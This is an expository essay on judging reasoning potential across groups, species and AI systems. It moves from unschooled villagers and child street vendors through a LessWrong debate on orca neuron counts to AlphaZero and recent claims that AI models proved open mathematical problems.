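The villagers' skill in geometry is also a poor predictor of their skill in arithmetic. Science News' *Geometric minds skip school* reports that Izard's group had earlier found that they couldn't add or otherwise manipulate numbers larger than five. Someone who tested only their arithmetic would have reached a very different conclusion about their abstract reasoning.

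### Arithmetic at the stall

Even within arithmetic, the result can depend on how the question comes up. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. Most of the working children also went to school, but they did a great deal of arithmetic that no teacher had set them.

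In Kolkata, the researchers sent people to pose as customers and ask child vendors for awkward amounts. A customer might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the total of 37 rupees and give 163 in change. Between 95 and 98 percent of the children calculated such sales correctly by the second try, mostly in their heads. The customers then revealed who they were and set school problems. Only 32 percent of the children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on paper, although only 13 percent had left school before the end of the year in which this is taught.

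The results from Delhi show the opposite pattern in the schoolchildren, who ran a pretend stall for the comparison.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real or pretend, by the second try | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Word problem about a shopper, first try, no paper | 36% | 1% |
| Spoken sums without a story | 64% | 78% |
| Spoken sums with the same numbers and a story | 72% | 73% |

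Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. The children couldn't have memorised the prices of such odd amounts, and 88 percent still got the total right when the researchers changed the price of their goods. Paying working children for correct answers made no difference. Encouragement reduced their stress but didn't improve their mathematics.

The two groups also calculated differently. Many working children broke a problem into easier ones, turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. That method works for any goods at any price. Many schoolchildren turned multiplication into long addition, writing out 24 eight times to find 24 × 8, and some then counted tally marks.

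Banerjee and colleagues conclude that neither kind of skill carries over to the other setting, but the last two rows of the table suggest a weaker conclusion. With the numbers held constant, removing the story lowered the working children's score by only eight percentage points. The much larger gap between the stall and written division must have a lot to do with other differences, such as the kind of sum and a written method they had never mastered. The schoolchildren's 1 percent is also hard to interpret, because they weren't allowed paper. In an earlier round, with paper and unlimited time, schoolchildren had solved 96 percent of problems about imaginary sales. So each group had skills that the wrong test would miss, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks a researcher compares.

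### What schooling adds to a test score

Working children who were still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the word problem about a shopper. School may have taught them to solve abstract problems, or children who were already good at them may have been more likely to stay.

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob separated these explanations in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), which combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. They used three kinds of comparison:

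- Among people with similar scores when young, those who stayed in education longer later scored about 1.2 IQ points higher for each extra year.
- When a new law kept pupils in school longer, each extra year added about 2.1 points.
- Children born just before the cut-off date for starting school are almost the same age as those born just after it, but have had a year more of lessons. They scored about 5.2 points higher.

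The last figure comes from children who were still at school, so some of the gain may fade. Nobody has shown that the gains add up over a whole education. If they did, twelve years at even the lowest rate would raise scores by about 14 points, nearly one standard deviation.

Scores have also risen over time, especially on tests that look least like school. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known of these, the test-taker chooses the piece that completes a pattern. This takes no words or facts, so many psychologists regarded the test as close to a pure measure of reasoning ability. The political scientist James Flynn reported in 1987 that Dutch men called up for military service in 1982 scored about 20 points higher on a test of this kind than those called up in 1952. By 1982 standards, the average man of 1952 would have scored 80, below about nine in ten of the younger men. Genes can't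 change that much in thirty years, and it is hard to believe that the average Dutchman of 1952 was so limited.

Flynn attributed the rise in test scores to modern life, which he said had taught people to sort things into categories and take hypothetical questions seriously. He cited Luria's villagers as people who did neither. He suggested that someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the correct answer on the test is that both are mammals. Other researchers give more weight to better food, smaller families or practice at taking tests, and the causes are still disputed. Genetic change isn't a serious explanation. In Norway scores rose and then fell, and Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both trends among brothers with the same parents.

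A test of abstract patterns can still compare people with much the same education, and above-level testing relies on this. It works badly when their educations differ, because nobody knows how much to adjust for the schooling some of them missed. Suppose the gifted child from the village where nobody counts past five reaches fifteen without any schooling, takes a matrices test and scores 85 on a scale set by schooled children. If each of the ten missing years lowered her score by 1.2 points, schooling would have brought her to 97, slightly below average. If each lowered it by 5.2 points, schooling would have brought her to 137, in the top 1 percent. To narrow that range, somebody would have to teach her and see how far she got.

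## Comparing species by brain and behaviour: the orca argument

Nobody has given a whale the years of teaching that a child gets, so claims about what whales could learn rest on evidence from their brains and their behaviour in the wild. Late in 2024 an author on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, suggested that orcas might be better than humans at abstract reasoning with similar schooling. The author dropped the idea within a few months.

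### Twice as many neurons

According to *Considerations on orca intelligence*, orcas have about 43 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, which matters most for reasoning, and humans have about 21 billion. To see whether such counts predict intelligence, the author and a friend rated how cleverly several species behave and plotted the ratings against cortical neuron counts. Mammals with more cortical neurons tended to score higher, while birds scored higher than their neuron counts predicted.

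These scores are weak evidence. The author calls them totally subjective, and both scorers probably knew which animals have a reputation for large brains. The scores also leave out humans, who would have been far above the trend. The proportional increase in neurons from chimpanzees to bottlenose dolphins is about as large as the increase from dolphins to humans, but the author thought intelligence increased much more from dolphins to humans. So the trend fails for the one species we know to be good at abstract reasoning.

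The author also argued that a large brain uses only a small share of an orca's energy, because an orca takes in about 50 times as many calories a day as a human. But since each extra neuron used a larger share of a human's energy, evolution may have improved human brains in other ways that orca brains lack.

On this view, orcas are like human foragers who were never taught mathematics, and their everyday lives may not show how well they could reason after training. The author gave a 45 percent chance that the average orca's potential is at least −2 SD on the human scale, and a 20 percent chance that it is at least +6 SD. The author expected very clever humans to beat orcas if the orcas were tested now, without that training.

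This leaves only a 25 percent probability for the range between −2 and +6 SD, which includes nearly all humans. The author's estimates therefore imply that if orcas are at least as capable as a person at −2 SD, the average orca has a 44 percent chance of matching the most gifted person in a billion. That is reasonable only if doubling the number of neurons increases intelligence enormously.

### Counting the neurons in a whale

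The figure of 43 billion comes from a single adult female. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, took samples from four places in her cortex, cut them into very thin slices and, in the mid-1980s, counted the neurons inside a small grid. The LessWrong post credits the optical fractionator, a more systematic way of sampling, but the paper describes a different procedure.

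The samples contained 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre on average. Grey matter, the part of the cortex that holds most of its neurons, made up 44 percent of her 6,215-gram brain, or about 2.64 million cubic millimetres. Multiplying the density by the volume gives about 43 billion neurons.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* that Ridgway's group mistakenly gave every layer of the cortex equal weight when averaging neuron density, although the outermost layer is thick and has almost no neurons. Correcting this would probably not change the overall result much. If the outermost layer took up a third of the thickness (an invented figure) and the others shared the rest equally, the total would still be about 35 billion neurons.

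Their more serious objection is that counts from slices sample too little tissue. They instead used the *isotropic fractionator* method on a minke whale whose brain weighed almost twice as much as a human's. They cut the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks, ground each block into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in small samples, using a stain to identify the nuclei of neurons. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An earlier study of slices had put the figure for minke whales at 12.8 billion after counting at most 215 neurons per brain. Humans have about 16 billion by the newer method.

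Whales evolved from hoofed mammals, and the minke whale had about as many neurons as the same method predicts for a hoofed mammal with a cortex of that size. Applying the rule for hoofed mammals to an orca gives 4.7 billion neurons, which is fewer than a chimpanzee has and about a ninth of the figure in the orca argument.

However, nobody has tested this prediction on an orca. Orcas are dolphins, only distantly related to minke whales. Ridgway and colleagues found a denser cortex in the orca than in a beaked whale with a third of its brain mass, so a rule that fits one whale may not fit another. Results from different methods differ just as much for pilot whales, which are also dolphins. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used slices and found about 37 billion cortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, more than in any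 mammal studied until then.

An isotropic count of a short-finned pilot whale gave 11.8 billion cortical neurons, nearly four times the predicted 3.0 billion. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped invent the method and co-wrote the minke paper, distrusts that count. Darwinian Conservatism's *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026) quotes an email in which she said the brain had been in preservative so long that nobody could be certain which nuclei belonged to neurons. If orcas exceeded their prediction by the same factor, they would have about 18 billion cortical neurons, slightly more than humans.

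It isn't clear why sampling too few neurons would make the older estimates too *high*, since a small sample normally produces errors in both directions and the 12.8 billion was an average over five minke brains. The slices may have come mostly from dense areas, or the stain in the newer method may miss some neurons. Ten billion missed neurons would be hard to notice among the 133 billion other cells that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted in the cortex. But comparisons on other species have found that the two methods agree when researchers sample enough tissue, and four places are very few for an orca's cortex, given that density in the minke whale varied almost fourfold from block to block.

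Even with a reliable count, we would not know what each neuron can do. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that minke neurons have fewer branches and points of connection than a giraffe's, although Ridgway's group warns that poor preservation may exaggerate the difference. All the minke's cortical neurons also contain a protein linked to heat production, compared with about a third in its hoofed relatives. One hypothesis is that whales evolved large brains to cope with cold water. Fields, in *Are Whales Smarter Than We Are?*, reports the rival view that their complex social lives drove the growth. Fields adds that whales lack one of the six layers found in the human cortex.

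### What doubling a brain adds

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the LessWrong post with a calculation. He started from differences among people and worked towards orcas:

1. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3 in humans. A person whose brain is 1 SD larger than average therefore has an IQ about 0.3 SD above average.
2. One SD of brain size is about 12 percent. Six increases of 12 percent, each on top of the last, make a doubling (1.12⁶ ≈ 2).
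3. Doubling the brain should add 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 SD of IQ.
4. Part of the correlation probably has other causes, since good nutrition, for instance, can improve both. Greenblatt lowered the gain to 1.2 SD.
5. Brains also differ in how well they use their size. A human brain is 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is 1.8 doublings and worth about 2.2 SD. Greenblatt guessed that this is half the gap in intelligence, and that other differences account for another 2.2 SD. He put orcas a further 1.8 SD behind chimpanzees on these other differences, and so 4 SD behind humans.
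6. An orca with twice the human brain gains 1.2 SD and loses 4, which leaves it at −2.8 SD.

Greenblatt then replaced his guesses with ranges: 0.4 to 3.6 SD for a doubling, a brain 1.5 to 2.5 times the human size, and a deduction of 1 to 8 SD for other differences. He reported that these gave the average orca about a 10 percent chance of being above +2 SD and about a 5 percent chance of being above +4 SD. He then divided both chances by about five, to 2 and 1 percent, because humans run a civilisation and orcas don't seem that clever. In effect, he judged that extremely clever orcas would be only a fifth as likely as less clever ones to behave the way real orcas do.

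Greenblatt's figures for orcas, 10 and 5 percent, look too high for the ranges he gave. Combining those ranges gives roughly 2 percent for +2 SD and well under 1 percent for +4 SD. He may have multiplied the gain per doubling by the *ratio* of brain sizes, which is about 2, instead of by the number of doublings, which is 1. Doing so gives figures close to his.

The LessWrong author objected that Greenblatt had confused neuron count with brain size. Orcas have about twice as many cortical neurons as humans, but their brains weigh about 4.7 times as much. The author put the weight ratio into Greenblatt's model and got a 19.4 percent chance of +6 SD, close to the original estimate. But 4.7 times the weight is about 2.2 doublings, and using doublings lowers the chance to about 3 percent.

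The central estimate depends heavily on which count is used. The table applies Greenblatt's 1.2 SD per doubling and his 4 SD deduction to each count.

| Measure of the orca brain | Compared with humans | Gain or loss from size | Average orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | 4.7 times | +2.7 SD | −1.3 SD |
| 43 billion neurons, with 21 billion for humans | 2.05 times | +1.2 SD | −2.8 SD |
| 18 billion, if orcas exceed their prediction as the pilot whale did | 1.1 times | +0.2 SD | −3.8 SD |
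| 4.7 billion, the prediction from hoofed mammals | 0.3 times | −2.2 SD | −6.2 SD |

### From one species to another

The author's main reply was that differences within a species are a poor guide to differences between species. A brain has many parts that must work together, and evolution has adjusted them to suit a brain of typical size. If a person is born with an unusually large brain, the rest of the system doesn't quite fit the extra tissue. If a whole species evolves larger brains, selection has time to readjust everything else.

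This is a reasonable objection, because Greenblatt's method extends a weak trend far beyond the data. A doubling of brain size is 6 SD, and hardly anyone has a brain more than 3 SD larger than average. But the objection implies only that the true gain could exceed 1.2 SD by some unknown amount. Greenblatt accepted that cortical neurons are a better measure than brain size and raised his figure to about 1.8 SD per doubling of neurons, which he thought made little difference to the result. The author later conceded that the misfit might be small over the range where most of the human data lie, which would make Greenblatt's method plausible.

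Comparing humans with chimpanzees is one way to check it. Greenblatt's figures put chimpanzees at −4.4 SD, and the author, who had once imagined something like −20, settled on between −12 and −6. (The author used "SD" here to mean the difference in ability between an average person and one at +1 SD.)

A larger gap between humans and chimpanzees doesn't necessarily raise the estimate for orcas. Suppose chimpanzees are at −10 SD. If half of that comes from brain size, each doubling is worth about 2.8 SD, but the other differences between humans and chimpanzees now account for 5 SD instead of 2.2. Subtracting those 5 SD and Greenblatt's further 1.8 SD for orcas puts the average orca at −4 SD, lower than before. If *all* of the gap comes from size, and orcas have no other disadvantage, a doubling is worth 5.5 SD and the average orca is at +5.5 SD.

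So the case for superhuman orcas depends on size explaining nearly everything that separates us from chimpanzees. The author believed that size matters much more than other adaptations, but offered this as an uncertain guess. The case also depends on how many cortical neurons orcas have. If the count is really 4.7 billion, giving size more importance would imply that orcas are less intelligent.

### A whole society of them

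In 2025, *I changed my mind about orca intelligence* lowered the chance that average orcas are at or above +6 SD from 20 percent to less than 1 percent, and gave about 2 percent for +4 SD. The author still thought it fairly likely that orcas are near human level. Greenblatt's calculation contributed to the change, but the author had already found another reason for doubt.

In the original argument, each orca was something like the gifted child in the village where nobody counts past five. A visitor could easily underrate the child, especially if her neighbours didn't understand her best ideas or pass them on after her death.

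But if the *average* orca were at +6 SD, each one would grow up and hunt among relatives about as clever as itself. When one found a better way to catch fish, the others would understand it at once, improve it and teach it to their young. Even without writing, knowledge should build up quickly over the generations. There are perhaps 50,000 orcas, so about 25,000 would be above +6 SD, compared with roughly a hundred of all the humans who have ever lived. It is hard to believe that they would leave no obvious sign of such ability.

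This is a good argument, and it exposes a mistake in the comparison with foragers. Human foragers show that a society can have the potential for algebra without having any algebra. But their everyday lives are full of reasoning, as Pinker pointed out in reply to Wallace, so they aren't an example of a society with great potential and no visible sign of it.

Orcas have impressive hunting techniques. Some groups swim side by side to make a wave that washes a seal off floating ice. In another reported hunt, a family pretended to give up and leave, while one orca stayed behind to catch the seal when it came out. Different populations hunt in different ways, and the young learn from their elders. This suggests that orcas are intelligent and have traditions of their own, but a society of 25,000 geniuses should have achieved much more.

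The argument assumes that clever animals can pass on what they work out. An orca can show a calf how to make a wave, but explaining why a plan failed last winter takes something like language. If orcas had great reasoning potential without the language to match, each one's discoveries might be lost when it died. Humans might then be able to train a potential that orcas couldn't train in each other. This possibility is much narrower than the original claim, because it requires evolution to have produced superb reasoning in animals that could hardly share its results.

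### Salmon and inbreeding

The author offered two pieces of evidence that orca societies don't solve their own problems, both about the southern residents, a population of fewer than 80 orcas that lives mainly off Washington and British Columbia. They eat mostly chinook salmon, which have become scarce, and they are often underfed. Their neighbours, the northern residents, seem to catch more chum and other fish. The author reasoned that a very intelligent society would have learned to catch whatever was available, either by itself or from its neighbours.

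The author got part of this from Claude, an AI model, and biologists describe the facts somewhat differently. In 2006 John Ford and Graeme Ellis reported that northern and southern resident orcas both seek out chinook, even when other salmon are far more common. Chinook are the largest and fattest salmon, so the preference makes sense when there are enough of them. Bradley Hanson and colleagues later identified prey from droppings and scraps, and found that the southern residents also eat a good deal of chum and coho salmon in autumn. Their preference for chinook therefore isn't good evidence that they lack the skill to catch other fish.

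Orcas' selective diets may be better evidence of rigid habits than of exceptional reasoning. In 1970 people captured several orcas from a population that hunts seals and other mammals, and offered them fish. The orcas refused it for about eleven weeks, and one died before the others began to eat salmon. They were captive and probably terrified, and people have also starved rather than eat strange food. Still, we would expect a society of exceptional reasoners to change its diet sooner when its usual food runs out.

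The other piece of evidence is that the southern residents hardly ever breed with other populations. Marty Kardos and colleagues reported in 2023 that these orcas are unusually inbred and that the more inbred ones tend to die younger. The author thought that a +6 SD society would have noticed this and found mates elsewhere.

Noticing that inbreeding shortens lives would be hard even for a genius. Orcas can live for many decades, the effect is only a difference in average lifespan, and pollution, noise and hunger also kill them. The Habsburgs had written family trees and still married their relatives for generations. People also made the southern residents' inbreeding worse by capturing or killing dozens of them for aquariums in the 1960s and 1970s. Lance Barrett-Lennard's genetic studies of the northern residents found that they usually mate with members of groups whose calls differ from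 their own, which avoids inbreeding without any need to understand it.

The general argument about societies therefore counts for more than these examples. It would be better supported by a problem that orcas could plainly see, had strong reason to solve and were physically able to solve.

### No hands and nothing to prove

People who replied to the retraction thought the author was now expecting too much. One pointed out that orcas live in water and have no hands. They can't light a fire, smelt metal or keep written records, so even +6 SD would bring them little technology. Fields similarly wonders how different life on earth would be if humans had flippers instead of hands.

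Orcas' lack of hands is a good reason not to count the absence of tools and cities against them. But it doesn't explain the absence of behaviour that needs no hands, such as quickly changing hunting methods when prey becomes scarce, or teaching those methods to a neighbouring population. The author's case rested on this kind of behaviour.

Another reply was that 50,000 orcas spread over all the oceans are too few to build up much knowledge, which the author agreed was a fair point. Small, scattered populations do lose skills more easily, because the only expert may die before teaching anyone. But human foragers have kept elaborate techniques going in groups of a few thousand, and a +6 SD learner should need far less repetition. Small numbers could explain why orcas have no science, but are a weaker explanation for why orcas do nothing that looks beyond human ability.

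Someone had also asked the author why clever orcas don't jump out of the water a prime number of times to show people that they can count. The author correctly replied that human foragers may not know about prime numbers either. A fairer test would use something orcas could know. One commenter suggested that a starving group might perform for passing boats, since humans sometimes rescue orcas.

Others doubted that orcas would have a reason to try. To an orca, humans are unpredictable, since we have freed some orcas and killed others, and it can't know that we would feed it for being clever. The commenter answered that some starving group of orcas would surely take the chance. That seems plausible, but the orcas would also have to guess which signals impress us, and we would have to notice them.

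Around 1900, orcas at Eden, in New South Wales, helped Aboriginal and other whalers hunt larger whales and took a share of the catch. So a lack of motive can't explain everything. This is good evidence that orcas can cooperate flexibly with another species, but wild bottlenose dolphins in Brazil also drive fish towards fishermen, and people don't generally take that as a sign of superhuman reasoning.

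### Teaching dolphins to follow sentences

We can learn more about an animal's potential by training it than by counting its neurons, and psychologists have trained a close relative of the orca. In the 1980s Louis Herman and colleagues taught bottlenose dolphins to carry out commands in small artificial languages. *Considerations on orca intelligence* reports that a dolphin told "hoop fetch ball" took the hoop to the ball, and when told "ball fetch hoop" it took the ball to the hoop. The dolphins also often followed longer commands, such as "surface pipe fetch bottom hoop", which meant taking the pipe at the surface to the hoop at the bottom.

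The two short commands contain the same three words, so a dolphin had to use word order to work out which object to move and which to leave in place. Following such a rule is a simple case of abstract reasoning. The dolphins learned it from years of training by humans, so the experiments show that they had the potential to follow such rules, but not that they were already using them in the sea.

The LessWrong author hoped orcas would do much better than bottlenose dolphins, because orca brains are much larger, and planned to teach them a language too. The project needed captive orcas or a permit to work with wild ones, and the author gave it up in January 2025 without running the experiment.

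According to the author, trainers have found that captive orcas often learn tricks a bit more slowly than bottlenose dolphins, though orcas are also less willing to take part. If a larger brain made animals much more efficient learners in general, we might expect orcas to learn faster. But learning a trick mostly means working out what the trainer wants, and a clever animal with no interest in the task may do badly at it.

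Captivity may also have held these orcas back. The author found that all the orcas then in captivity had been born there or caught by the age of three or four. They had little to do and few adults to learn from. The author compared them with Genie, an American girl whose father kept her isolated until she was 13 and who never learned normal grammar. Her case is a poor model for an orca because it involved severe abuse as well as isolation. Still, an animal raised in a bare tank may well not develop its full abilities.

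Recordings of wild whales avoid the problem of captivity, but researchers have so far learned little about reasoning from them. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues reported that sperm whales combine variations in the rhythm and tempo of their clicks to make a large set of distinct calls. Orcas learn their calls from their group, and different groups have different dialects. But a rich set of sounds can serve just to distinguish groups. Until researchers know what the calls mean, they can't tell whether any expresses a relation, as "hoop fetch ball" does.

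A repeat of Herman's experiments would be a much better test. Researchers could teach the same artificial language to young orcas and young bottlenose dolphins with similar upbringings, then compare how many lessons each species needed and how complex a command it could eventually follow. Using new objects in the final tests would prevent the animals from relying on memorised commands. If the orcas learned no faster than the dolphins and could follow no more complex commands, their much larger brains would be poor evidence of greater reasoning potential, whatever the correct neuron count turns out to be.

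## What superhuman potential would look like from outside

Teaching orcas and dolphins the same artificial language would take years. Meanwhile, an observer can only watch what a mind does with the experience it happens to get. Watching can still be informative if the observer knows which signs to expect and what else could cause or hide them.

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a human example. In 1913, as a 25-year-old clerk in Madras without a degree, he sent about 120 theorems to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. He had learned much of his mathematics from an old book of about 5,000 results, mostly without full proofs. Some of the theorems were already known and a few were wrong, but others were new and astonished Hardy. Ramanujan had studied far less than Hardy's colleagues but could do things they couldn't. He had written to two other Cambridge mathematicians before Hardy, and neither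 had helped him.

### Four signs

A mind with superhuman potential should usually learn faster than the best humans from the same experience. Suppose that after fifty worked examples of a new kind of puzzle, the best of a hundred students scores 60 percent and a newcomer scores 95 percent. Better reasoning would explain the gap, but so would earlier practice at similar puzzles, or going over each example a thousand times while the students read it once. Superhuman potential may also not show up as faster learning. A crow with no interest in cards learns nothing from them, whatever its ability, and a slow starter like Otto may eventually reach a higher level than those who learn faster at first.

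Learning one subject should also help such a mind in more distant subjects than it would help a person. People do poorly at this kind of transfer. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a trial in 100 English primary schools and reported in 2016 that 30 hours of chess lessons made no difference to children's mathematics a year later. If a mind with no previous exposure to chemistry studied only knots and then made rapid progress in chemistry, that would be extraordinary. Unfamiliar notation could hide real transfer, as algebra symbols would for the gifted child.

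A third sign is solving problems that no human solves after equal exposure. The exposure has to be equal because a problem can stay open for reasons other than difficulty, such as few people having tried it. Luck can also produce this sign, since one of a million people guessing at a problem may be right. A solver can also go unnoticed if nobody poses a hard enough problem or, as at Cambridge, if nobody reads the answer.

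Finally, a mind that reasons unusually well should invent concepts or notations without being asked. Someone who keeps seeing the same pattern can name it and then reason with the name, as mathematicians did when they began using letters for unknown numbers. But a new symbol may only abbreviate an idea learned elsewhere. And an animal that can't write, or has nobody to talk to, may have concepts that leave no trace.

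### Faster, more numerous, better read

A mind can also get superhuman results without reasoning better than a human. If engineers could run the mind of a competent but unexceptional mathematician as a computer program at 100 times normal speed, she would finish forty years of work in five months. With a perfect memory of every published paper, she would never overlook a known theorem. If she had one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of a thousand independent copies of her would solve it. Ten thousand years of practice would make her very good at whatever she practised. She might well publish more than any human in history and still be no better than before at seeing how unfamiliar things relate.

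In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished minds that are superhuman because they are fast, or because many of them work together, from minds whose thinking is of higher quality. The distinction matters a lot for judging potential, because engineers can add speed and copies to an ordinary mind. It may not matter much to somebody worried about the consequences, since Bostrom also suggested that any of these kinds of mind could eventually build the others.

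A tester can separate superhuman potential from an AI system's other advantages by removing those advantages one at a time. The tester can run a single copy of the system, limit its computing, accept only one answer, and give the human competitors the same library. The amount of training is the hardest advantage to remove because its effects are already part of the system.

### Forty-four million games of chess

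AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described in 2018, shows what volume of training can do. It was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6.

AlphaZero's full chess training run took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and covered 44 million games. A person who plays ten games a day plays 73,000 in twenty years and would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero reached 73,000 games in roughly its first minute of training, when it was presumably still playing very badly. Its training for the board game Go covered 140 million games.

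The comparison is not entirely fair to AlphaZero, which had to discover everything for itself, while human players have books, teachers and centuries of other people's discoveries. But although its play is evidence of what this kind of system can achieve after tens of millions of games, it is hardly any evidence that the system learns efficiently.

AlphaZero showed something like the fourth sign. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from its play that human games lacked and showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions of the same kind. So an enormous amount of practice can lead a system to concepts that are new to the best humans.

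Later researchers limited their systems to human amounts of play. One common test allows about two hours on each of 26 old Atari video games, close to the practice given to the professional games tester whose scores serve as the human standard. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their system EfficientZero scored slightly above the tester in the median game. An earlier system needed about 500 times as much play for similar results.

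EfficientZero's results varied widely around the median. It scored over ten times as much as the tester at Breakout, where a player bats a ball at a wall and quick, exact reactions help. It scored less than a tenth as much as the tester at Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Both had two hours of play, but EfficientZero reused its play many times in training, so the amount of processing wasn't equal.

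People also bring prior knowledge to such games. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues replaced the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple game with meaningless textures. People then took much longer to finish it, while a learning program did about as well as before. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built ideas about objects, agents and goals into a system, which then learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people did. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from prior knowledge, such as what ladders are for, and less from a better way of learning.

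### Why had the models discovered nothing?

By early 2025, language models could pass difficult exams in many subjects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking his guests why models that had memorised almost everything people know hadn't made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice when facts about different symptoms together point to a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025).

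His argument has three premises:

1. The models hold most of recorded knowledge.
2. A mind that held so much knowledge and could reason even moderately well would make discoveries.
3. The models have made none.

It follows that they can't reason even moderately well.

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, draws a similar conclusion from his own life. He recalls being a straight-A student and then a mediocre researcher, because he could answer any exam question but found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He argues that AI developers are building models like the student he was. They test models on questions with known answers, while the great advances came from people who asked what nobody else had asked, as Copernicus did about the earth and the sun.

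Wolf's standard is high enough to exclude the 37th move that DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Go experts, but Wolf considers it a superb answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. He expected AI models to soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs, and he didn't think that would meet his standard either. He suggested that a fair test would use a recent discovery the model had not read about, which is similar to the proposed test with text up to 1911.

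The second premise is weaker than it looks, because knowing two facts doesn't mean having considered them together. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take some 16,000 years, and nearly every pair would be useless.

Humans miss such connections as well. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared papers on fish oil with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers is poor. According to the first set, fish oil makes blood less viscous. According to the second, patients' blood tends to be too viscous. The two sets rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported this for some patients. This is the kind of discovery Patel described, and doctors, who are able to reason, could have made it earlier from published papers.

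Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, offers two further reasons why a capable model might discover nothing. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't build on its own earlier thoughts. Gwern knows of no person with a comparable loss of memory who produced a major new idea. A model also works only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander without one and sometimes come up with new ideas. Gwern proposes a program that repeatedly picks two random facts, has one model look for a link between them, and has another judge whether the link is interesting. This might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, which would explain why nobody was running such a program for customers.

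Cowen's own answer in 2023 was that the models had perhaps made discoveries but nobody had asked them, though by 2025 he was less sure.

### Then the proofs arrived

The first widely announced success was a mistake. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

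In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In August the company published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and estimated that finding them cost about $2,000 in computing. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

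Announcements like these are hard to evaluate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that companies publish their successes without their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much humans helped. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore set the terms of their test in advance. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems, choosing those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

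GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved five when given larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total.

One of the five concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number can be. He conjectured that for n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes for some large enough sets. Its cheaper successful attempt took 27 hours and cost $405.

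Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, the work of a model it hadn't released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average cost of a result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company claims full solutions to 63 percent of the problems and had given the model about 4,000 in all. It later announced further results. By early December, outside checking was still far from complete:

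| Claim | Checking so far |
|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions (September) | Lean accepted all five proofs |
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow (September) | A proof passed in Lean, but it differs from the one in the paper |
| The 722 manuscripts (October) | About 42 percent of main results have Lean proofs; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 |
| A proof that Yang–Mills theory, used in physics, is mathematically sound (October) | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |
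| The exact growth rate for the cost of multiplying matrices (November) | Lean covers part of the result |

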